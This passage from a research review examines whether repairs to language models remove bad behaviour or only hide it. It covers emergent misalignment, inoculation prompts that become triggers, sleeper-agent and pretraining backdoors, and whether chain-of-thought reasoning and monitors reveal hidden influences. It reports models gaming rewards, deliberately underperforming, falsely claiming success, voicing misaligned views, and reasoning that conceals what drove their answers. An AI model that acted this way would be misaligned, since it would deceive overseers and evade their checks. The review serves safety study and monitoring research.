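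Switching off a few late attention heads in the ROME-edited model lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised that of the new one from 16.5% to 20.7%. This would fit the edit suppressing the old association but leaving it in the weights. But the prompts contained the old answer, so the heads may partly have been copying it from the text.

### Comparing the edit with the model's own knowledge

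Unedited models also fail many multi-step questions, so a low score alone doesn't show that an edit was shallow. In Shi's experiments, the original models answered only 51% to 54% of the two-step questions from their own knowledge. A fair test therefore counts only the questions that the original model could answer. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered 37% of those correctly with the new fact, so the edit accounts for a large part of the failure.

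Shi located the problem inside the network. To name the spouse of Tarnwick's head, a model has to represent the phrase "the head of Tarnwick" as Keller by its middle layers and keep doing so for several more. After fine-tuning, the model gave the new name when asked directly, but its activation at such phrases was no closer to the new person or place than before. The second step of the reasoning still worked once it received the right input. When Shi replaced that activation with the one the original model has when it reads the new name in a neutral sentence, accuracy in Qwen2.5 rose from 21–28% to about 55%.

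His remedy adds a term to the training loss:

ℓ_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the edited model's activation at the end of "the head of Tarnwick", and e is the original model's activation at "Tom Keller" in "This is about Tom Keller". Another term keeps the activation for the same phrase steady when it names other companies. With both terms, the three models answered 62% to 71% of the two-step questions, more than with their original facts, though the training included no multi-step questions. But of the two-step questions about other subjects that the models had answered correctly before the edit, they still answered only 46% to 66% correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse, at 26% to 42%, but this is still a large side effect for a change to one fact.

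Other recent methods also target the path between steps. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) maps the circuit a model uses for a multi-step question and adapts the weights along it. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores changes in a separate memory and reports gains on questions with up to four steps, using written reasoning. *ACE* (2025) reports that when the last part of its edit was disabled, the intermediate steps still showed the new fact but the final answer failed. An edit that only inserted the answer at the end would not have changed those steps.

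### Supplying the fact in the prompt or in many documents

The simplest alternative is to put the new fact in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. On RippleEdits, this scored an average of 29 points higher than ROME for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Zhong and colleagues' version splits a question into steps and looks up each one in a list of edits. GPT-J answered 38.9% of the multi-step questions correctly this way, close to its score before editing, but only 14.2% when the list held the edits for 3,000 questions at once.

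The advantage persists in newer comparisons. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. After single edits with ROME, the model gave the new answer 36% of the time and correctly handled its consequences 18% of the time. With retrieval, which finds the relevant fact and adds it to the prompt, the figures were 85% and 42%. The paper also describes edited models that started with the new answer but returned to the outdated fact in their written reasoning.

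Putting an edited fact in the prompt can also interfere with reasoning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) compared models' reasoning plans before and after such edits on 300 MQuAKE questions. Only the changed fact should have differed between the plans, giving a similarity score of 1.00, but no method scored above 0.65.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents as ways to give Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. They tested this fact indirectly, for example by asking for smart-oven code or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit did poorly. With the other two methods, the false facts carried over to these tasks, but the prompted models often gave up the claim when another model argued against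 it, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it.

The documents described a world in which the fact was true, including some of its implications, so part of this success may come from teaching the model those implications directly. Success also depended on how plausible the fact was. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

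### What carries over to safety behaviour

When a developer trains a model on the exact scenario of a safety evaluation it failed, the patch is much like a factual edit and can be tested with corresponding controls. The developer can test situations that call for the same judgement but a different output, such as a tool call instead of a written refusal. Harmless requests that resemble the patched one serve the same purpose as the negated question, and the unpatched model provides the baseline.

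The failure rates carry over less well to safety training. ROME edits one association for one name, whereas most safety training uses many varied examples, which makes it more like Slocum and colleagues' documents. The consequences of a safety rule are also less definite than those of a fact. If Keller runs Tarnwick, then Tarnwick's head has Keller's nationality, but a rule against helping with break-ins doesn't settle whether a model should explain to a hobbyist how locks work. A model that answers the hobbyist may have failed to generalise the rule, or it may have sensibly judged that the rule doesn't apply. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated factual beliefs, and they say their results may not cover normative beliefs.

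## Retraining a misaligned model: good behaviour that depends on context

Factual edits often change too little, but fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent or reverse this, and most work on the usual test questions. But some of the resulting models still behave badly when a prompt resembles the data that caused the problem, so the fix limited the old behaviour to such prompts instead of replacing it.

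### Broad misalignment from insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for ordinary help and the reply was code with a security flaw it didn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. These answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and harmful advice. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

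Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code. They also found that all their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when asked to reply in a Python template, including models that had seemed unaffected on the plain questions.

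### Persona features and quick retraining

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features, they found those whose activation had risen most after training on bad data and steered the model with them. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

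The proposed explanation is that a model learns to represent many kinds of character in pretraining. Activating the feature for a malicious character makes bad advice more probable, which lowers the loss on bad examples, so training strengthens that feature. The feature then affects answers on every other subject too. In support of this, steering the original model towards the feature lowered its loss on all the bad-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the good ones.

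The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct examples for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Afterwards, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned when the examples were secure code, and 0.5% when they were good health advice.

The study also measured a wider set of bad behaviours, and some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers suggest that good examples from another field may mainly suppress the broad misalignment without reversing the original training.

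In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in reply length. When that difference was removed, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. This is a reason to check OpenAI's data for the same flaw, though it doesn't show that the flaw is there.

### Mixing good data with bad

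In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three proposed fixes with prompts that resembled the bad training data. Their main cue was a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the user's message) that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. They use the term conditional misalignment for bad behaviour that appears only with such cues. Even without a fix, a prompt that evokes coding raises the rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65% in GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone.

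One proposed fix is to mix the bad data with good data. The researchers combined insecure code with ordinary, helpful chat replies in various proportions. When 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 25.0% were misaligned under the code format. Reducing the insecure code to 20% lowered the code-format rate only to 22.3%. GPT-4.1's rate stayed at or below about 2% on the standard questions, but was 43.3% and 31.2% under the code format with the same two mixes. A small share of chat data was therefore enough to make the models look aligned in chat, but adding much more did little to improve their behaviour under the code format.

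The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip. The model matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, so that benchmark would not have revealed the problem either.

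In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) explain conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation, like the shortcuts that Geirhos and colleagues described. If a dataset combines bad security advice with good answers on other subjects, the security context appears only with bad answers, so a model can use the context alone to predict what kind of answer to give. Adding more good data from other subjects will not remove this correlation, because that data contains no good answers about security.

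To test the explanation, Mai and Kaczér trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice and added good examples equal to 20% of the dataset. In some versions, half of the added examples were copies of the other half, with an extra sentence attached to the user's message and the good answer unchanged. They then asked general questions preceded by one sentence about the user's situation in the relevant field. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

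| Good examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary examples, no copies | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half are plain copies | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half are copies with a sentence from everyday chat | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half are copies with a sentence from the fine-tuning data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The last four versions had the same amount of added data, so the differences in their results came from the attached sentence. A sentence from everyday chat provided most of the benefit, which suggests that the model had partly learned to react to any description of a situation before a question.

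This is good evidence for their explanation, though from one small model. The repair covers only the kinds of cue that occur in the training prompts. When asked for advice in the field of the bad data, the models still gave misaligned answers 93% to 99% of the time. Mai and Kaczér wanted to preserve the narrow task, because a company that fine-tunes models for customers may not know whether the data are harmful.

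### Good data after bad

Developers often discover misalignment only after the training that caused it, so Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good chat examples. With all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, under the code format.

The remaining 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400, since the researchers asked eight questions 100 times each in three training runs. Without the code format there was about one such answer, and the original GPT-4o gave none. The good examples removed nearly all of the misalignment even in the context where it had been strongest.

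Later benign training worked much better than mixing, which left 22.3% of answers misaligned under the code format even with four good examples for every bad one. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may have used different amounts of data. A plausible reason for the difference is that later training contains no bad examples, which in a mix keep reinforcing the link between code and misbehaviour. The remaining rate after later training, about one misaligned answer in 250, could still matter in a widely used model, and other cues might have produced more. But on this evidence, later training comes much closer to replacement than mixing does.

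### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts instead of adding data. Developers insert an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, train the model on replies that show it, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on replies written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still replied in English. When the training data was insecure code or either of two other datasets, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated emergent misalignment.

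Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad replies less surprising. If the model is already likely to give a malicious reply after such an instruction, training on that reply does less to change its general behaviour. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) report a result that fits this explanation. The instructions that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training were also the most effective at preventing the model from learning it.

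Training still changes the model, however, and because every bad example contains the instruction, the model can fit the data by learning to misbehave whenever that text is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even arbitrary fixed prompts can confine a learned trait to contexts that contain them. Some of the apparent benefit of inoculation may come from this narrowing, in which case the instruction becomes a trigger for the bad behaviour.

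The prompts that trigger misaligned answers can be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, using the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction as an inoculation. The model later gave misaligned answers under innocent system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

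They also used a dataset in which 90 answers matched Hitler's biography and shared an unusual format. When prompted in that format, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then inoculated ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, nine of these models almost never gave that name. With the inoculation prompt, the nine gave it nearly 100% of the time, and they still gave it at a substantial rate when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between training runs, and models inoculated with a different prompt gave the name again only when prompted with very similar wording.

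Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tried to predict which prompts trigger misaligned answers. Their inoculated Qwen2.5-7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time by default and 48.1% under the inoculation prompt. For each test prompt, the researchers measured the activation just before the reply and compared it with the average activation on the inoculated training examples. The closer the two were, the more misaligned answers the prompt tended to produce. The rank correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for a measure of text similarity between prompts. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51. Kwon and colleagues did not change the activations, so they don't know whether this similarity causes the misbehaviour.

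Other results suggest that inoculation does more than create a trigger. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, it reduced emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Some of the protection remained even with the inoculation prompt present, which a pure trigger would not explain. But *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* describes a case where suppressing the bad behaviour would not be enough. A sycophantic model agrees with a user's false claims, so a repaired one has to reject the claim and give the right answer, which models rarely did after inoculation.

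### Training on the model's own replies and on reasoning

Most of these experiments train a model on replies from another source, without written reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model instead trains on its own replies and often reasons in writing first. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two differences separately, using deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions and an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers.

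After training on its own replies, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% after training on replies from Qwen3-32B. Similar and opposite prompts no longer triggered misalignment. In another experiment, training on its own replies helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

To test the effect of reasoning, the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers from Qwen3-32B. Under the exact inoculation prompt, DeepSeek gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time if Qwen had answered without reasoning, 6.3% if Qwen had reasoned first but the reasoning was removed from the training data, and 3.1% if the reasoning was left in. The researchers suggest that the reasoning provides an innocent explanation for the wrong answer, such as the user having asked for one as a game.

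That explanation directly applies only to the smaller drop, from 6.3% to 3.1%, because the model in the 6.3% case was trained on replies without any reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues think the format of those replies, which kept the empty reasoning markers, may have had its own effect. Reasoning was also switched off during the test, which made the test less like the training data for the model trained on full reasoning. Part of the improvement could therefore depend on context.

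### Safety training in chat and behaviour on tasks

Insecure-code datasets are artificial, but a related failure occurred in a more realistic setting. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and then became misaligned more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, RLHF on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in agentic tests. Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in the Anthropic study, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

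RLHF on chat had therefore narrowed the misalignment, much as mixing in chat data did. The cue here is a whole type of use, one that matters more as companies deploy models as agents.

In a 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the effect in open models. The models often learned to cheat, but the resulting misalignment was inconsistent and appeared mostly in certain tests. One version of Olmo 7B behaved badly in 65% of runs of a test called Frame Colleague but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of Betley and colleagues' questions. A comparison model without the chance to cheat also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so cheating may not account for all of the 65%. Golechha and colleagues did not follow this training with RLHF, so their study doesn't test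 whether chat training hides the misalignment. It does show that chat questions can miss most of a model's bad behaviour even when no safety training has suppressed it.

Developers can miss such behaviour in their own products. In a 2026 alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as it later found in its production models. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The earlier audits may have missed the misalignment for reasons other than context.

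### Triggers planted on purpose

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues had deliberately produced this kind of split behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to behave maliciously when a trigger appeared in the prompt and normally otherwise. The triggered behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour.

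A trigger planted during pretraining can also survive later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes models whose pretraining data contained 0.1% poisoned text. With the more effective of two kinds of poisoned text, the trigger still worked after clean supervised, preference and reinforcement training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. It worked better in larger models, and the poison did not reduce the models' general ability.

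These experiments show that a model can still respond harmfully to a trigger after standard safety training. They are weaker evidence about how long accidental triggers last, because an attacker chooses a trigger that ordinary training data are unlikely to contain. The accidental link between code and misalignment, by contrast, nearly disappeared after training on 10,000 ordinary chat examples.

### Whether persona features would reveal the remainder

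OpenAI's toxic persona feature might detect conditional misalignment that test questions miss. Its activation rose substantially when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the main test. Activation was also higher in a GPT-4o model trained on examples of cheating on coding tasks, which scored 0% misalignment on that test but was more deceptive on others. When Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on health advice, the feature's activation fell but stayed above its original level.

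In all of these cases, however, the researchers measured the feature on ordinary evaluation prompts. If a cue activates the malicious character, the feature may look normal on every prompt without the cue. Wang and colleagues did not report testing their retrained models on prompts that resembled the insecure-code data. The model retrained on secure code would probably have done well because, unlike the model retrained on health advice, it had seen good answers in the context of the bad ones, which Mai and Kaczér found to be important.

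A more promising measurement would use the bad training examples as prompts. Wang and colleagues did this before any repair, comparing activations on 100 examples from each bad dataset with those of the original model. The toxic persona feature had the 58th-largest increase, high enough for a researcher reading the list to notice. Repeating the comparison after a repair would put the model in the context where a remainder is most likely to appear. Like Kwon and colleagues' method, this would require the developer to know which data had caused the problem. Even then, a remainder as small as 0.41% might barely change an average.

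It is also unclear how reliable such signals are across models and datasets. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment. Training against the signal might also make it useless. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised misalignment features during training, but training had bypassed the penalty by the second pass through the data.

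## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

A chain of thought is much easier to check than a model's activations, since searching those for a misaligned persona requires access to the network and some idea of what to look for. If the hypothetical coding model stops writing that it will look up the expected test results, a developer can see the difference in minutes. Whether this shows that the fix replaced the model's reasoning depends on how faithfully the text reflects that reasoning, and the fix may have changed that too. The developer therefore needs to measure faithfulness in the repaired model rather than rely on an earlier figure.

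Nobody can compare a model's written reasoning with its whole computation, so researchers use indirect tests. Some introduce something to influence the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Others change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

### The hint experiment

The usual test for undisclosed influences has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
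2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to D.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases admits that the hint affected the answer.

Only the hint differs between the two runs, so a switch to D suggests that the hint influenced the answer. If the model then justifies D on scientific grounds without mentioning the professor, its written reasoning omits a probable influence on its answer.

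Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they showed that an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or a pattern in the position of the correct options, could shift a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied six kinds of hint to reasoning models. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't simply due to a lack of space.

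The Anthropic study also tested a case closer to the coding example, in which reinforcement learning taught models to exploit a flaw in their training environment. The models mentioned the exploit in their reasoning in under 2% of cases, so a developer who looked for this cheating by reading the reasoning would have missed nearly all of it.

### What open models admit

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with hints that always pointed to a wrong option. With the five hints that consisted of added text, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged the reasoning, found that it mentioned relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

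These higher figures don't show that reasoning has become more faithful since 2025. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39% in one and 74.8% in the other. Young used more explicit hints and a judge with a broader definition of admission, and the company serving the model may have updated it. The choice of judge alone can change the result a great deal. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% when Claude was the judge and 98.9% under a method that combined keywords with a panel of three other models. A rate from this test therefore means little by itself, though a developer could still compare a model before and after a fix by using the same hints and judge.

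In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched models' reasoning and final answers separately for words related to a misleading hint. Of the 10,506 responses whose answer matched the hint, 55.4% mentioned it only in the reasoning, 0.5% only in the final answer, 32.4% in both and 11.8% in neither.

| Hint | Reasoning admits relying on it (Claude's judgement) | Reasoning mentions it, answer does not (keywords) |
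|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 72.2% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 62.7% |

Someone who reads only the answers would therefore miss most of the hints that the reasoning mentions. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93.0% of the time and never in its answers. The omission may not be concealment, because the prompt asked the models to select one option, and a short answer may give no reasons.

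The keyword figures also overstate how much the reasoning reveals. For the hint about an earlier answer, the reasoning contained a keyword in about 80% of cases, but Claude found an admission in only 35.5%. One keyword was "consistent", which a model can use without referring to the hint. A model can also mention the hint without admitting that it influenced the answer, for example by noting that a professor favours D and then presenting its choice of D as independent.

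Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning, at relatively low rates, on ordinary prompts without hints.

### Influences that arrive through tools

An agent may learn from an email or a browser history, rather than from the question itself, what a user wants to hear. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this changes what a model discloses in its reasoning. In one of their scenarios, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. A clue to the user's politics appears either in the message or in the result of a tool call. The clue is either a plain summary, such as a profile of the user, or raw material from which the model has to infer the preference.

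The researchers required more than a mention of the preference. The reasoning had to record a decision to fit the answer to it. They then calculated

unrecorded influence = (share of answers that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

and counted only cases where the same model had taken no firm position without the clue. In all 15 open-weight models, this rate was higher when the clue came through a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. The wording of the clue was identical in both places. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it.

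Asking for more disclosure did not reliably help. When models were told to attribute every piece of information to its source, seven showed a smaller gap between how openly their reasoning mentioned clues from tools and clues in the user's message, and four showed a larger one. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less open about clues in the user's message. The researchers wrote the tool calls, so the models continued from a search they had not chosen to make. Still, if a developer tests a repaired agent with hints in the user's message, its reasoning may be less open about what it finds through tools than it was in the test.

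### Changing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

The other family of tests checks whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and then had the model answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) explains that if the answer changes, it depended at least partly on the text. If a model gives the same answer after only the first third of its reasoning, the rest probably made little difference.

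Rewording the reasoning tests whether its choice of words carries a hidden code. A paraphrase that stopped halfway would corrupt such a code, and the model would have to start its reasoning again. Instead, the models' answers came steadily closer to the original ones as the paraphrase covered more of the text, so hidden codes were not an important source of their accuracy.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step of a model's reasoning and deletes everything after it, repeating this at different positions to find where the reasoning most influences the answer. According to Young, the influence declines after a point 70% to 85% of the way through. Young also describes work by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who used probes on activations and found that models often reach an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that doesn't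 affect it.

However, an unchanged answer is ambiguous. The model may not have used the written reasoning, or it may have corrected for the inserted mistake. It may also have been able to reach the same answer in several ways.

### Dependence and disclosure

The two families of tests can give conflicting results for the same piece of reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran the hint experiment on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In every setting, at least 80% of the cases counted as unfaithful because the reasoning didn't mention the hint. When they replaced that reasoning with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. The reasoning had therefore affected those answers even though it left out the hint.

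They also measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the reasoning. Let P(D | q, c) be the probability of the hinted answer D, given question q and reasoning c. Let q′ be the question with the hint, and c′ the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. Then

direct effect = P(D | q′, c) − P(D | q, c)

indirect effect = P(D | q, c′) − P(D | q, c)

The indirect effect is measured by giving the model the hint-influenced reasoning with the hint removed from the prompt. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets, so the hint worked partly by changing the model's reasoning. A reader of that reasoning would see part of how the model reached D, but not why it argued for D.

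Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since no short text can list every influence on a large computation. To support this, they sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated how often at least one in a group of 16 acknowledged the hint. With the professor hint, the figure for one model was close to 90%. This shows that the model can acknowledge the hint, but a developer usually reads only one chain of thought, and single chains may still rarely acknowledge it. If each had an independent 13% chance of doing so, at least one in 16 would do so 89% of the time.

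Reasoning can also shape an answer while giving a false account of what caused it. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers asked a 7-billion-parameter model for a haiku about a quark and inserted the concept "antibiotic" into its activations. The user never changed the request, but the model reasoned that they had corrected it from a quark to antibiotics, and it wrote the haiku about antibiotics. Because the answer follows from the reasoning, a test that edits the reasoning could well find that the answer depends strongly on it, even though the reasoning is wrong about where the idea came from.

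A dependence test could show that the repaired coding model's written plan determines the program it writes, but not whether something the plan does not mention, such as the visible test cases, determined the plan.

### Monitoring when a task needs written reasoning

Copying an option from a hint takes almost no computation, so a model can do it without writing anything down. On a harder task, the model can leave out less of its reasoning. Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* that long, step-by-step reasoning has to pass through the text, because the network does only a limited amount of computation for each token.

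The research nonprofit METR tested this by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. This is a strong argument against the pessimistic reading of the hint experiment. It applies best to complicated misbehaviour, such as planning sabotage across several files. A lie about having finished a task, or a refusal learned as a habit, may need no written reasoning.

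*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, measures monitorability, which it defines as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is cheating. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, since clear reasoning in French is no use to a monitor that can't read French. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), by the same researchers, explains why monitorability doesn't require complete faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4, which makes its written reasoning incomplete, but a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow the calculation.

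Their basic score is

monitorability = (true positive rate) × (true negative rate)

The true positive rate is the share of cheating that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest work that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

In hint experiments, Guan and colleagues adjust the monitor's score because some models would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags the hint's influence in at least 71% of those answers gets the maximum true-positive score. Young makes no such correction, so some of the answer switches in that experiment may be chance changes that the model had no reason to explain.

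Another of their tests comes closer to checking the reasoning process. Experts chose mathematics and physics problems whose answers are hard to guess and listed the theorems that could lead to each answer. A model that answers correctly has almost certainly used one of these theorems, so the monitor looks for it in the model's written reasoning.

Across the whole set of tests, monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The clearest exception was a set of tasks with broken tools, where the model only had to falsely claim success. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at reading the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

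Monitorability held up on average through two large reinforcement-learning runs at OpenAI, neither of which put direct pressure on the style or content of the reasoning. Penalising what the reasoning reveals can make it less informative. One apparent decline, in a test for deliberate underperformance, was a measurement error. The model had almost stopped underperforming on purpose, so the score mostly reflected random wrong answers. OpenAI now reports monitorability in the documents it publishes with new reasoning models. Outsiders can't easily check every company in the same way, because some show only a summary of the reasoning.

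A high score would help a developer detect concealment, since a monitor could notice that the coding model is still cheating in a new form. It would help less with detecting suppression, because if a learned block makes the model write honest programs, its reasoning may accurately describe the honest solution without any trace of the old process.

### Training models to report their influences

Ordinary training does little to encourage faithful reasoning because it scores replies one at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that scoring single replies can't specify some properties, because those properties are relations between replies. For example, whether a model "chose D because of the professor" depends partly on what it would have chosen without the professor.

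Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn that relation into a training signal. The model answers a question with a cue, such as the user's opinion, and again without it. A second model, the simulator, sees the reasoning and answer from the run with the cue and predicts the answer from the run without it. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right:

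F = 1 if the predicted answer equals the actual answer without the cue, and 0 otherwise

When the simulator's prediction is wrong, the original model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning, stating that the cue influenced it, so that the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. Citing the cue every time wouldn't work, because the prediction would be wrong whenever the cue had made no difference.

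The training raised the share of cue-influenced answers that a monitor detected in GPT-OSS-120B from 12% to 87% on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with false alarms below 3%. It also helped with cues that were not included in it. Instructions to reason faithfully were much less effective in Qwen3-235B, and a higher reasoning setting made little difference in GPT-OSS-120B.

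In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and suggests that it wasn't. Before the training, the model noted the user's opinion, called the act minor and agreed with the user, but didn't mention that the opinion had affected its answer. Afterwards, it wrote an argument that the act was wrong and a statement that it would adjust its response to the user's view, then gave the same answer as before. Its reasoning had become more accurate, but it was still sycophantic. Hase and Potts intended this, since their method rewards the model for accurately reporting what it relies on, whatever that is. The training doesn't repair the sycophancy, though it could make a later repair easier to check.

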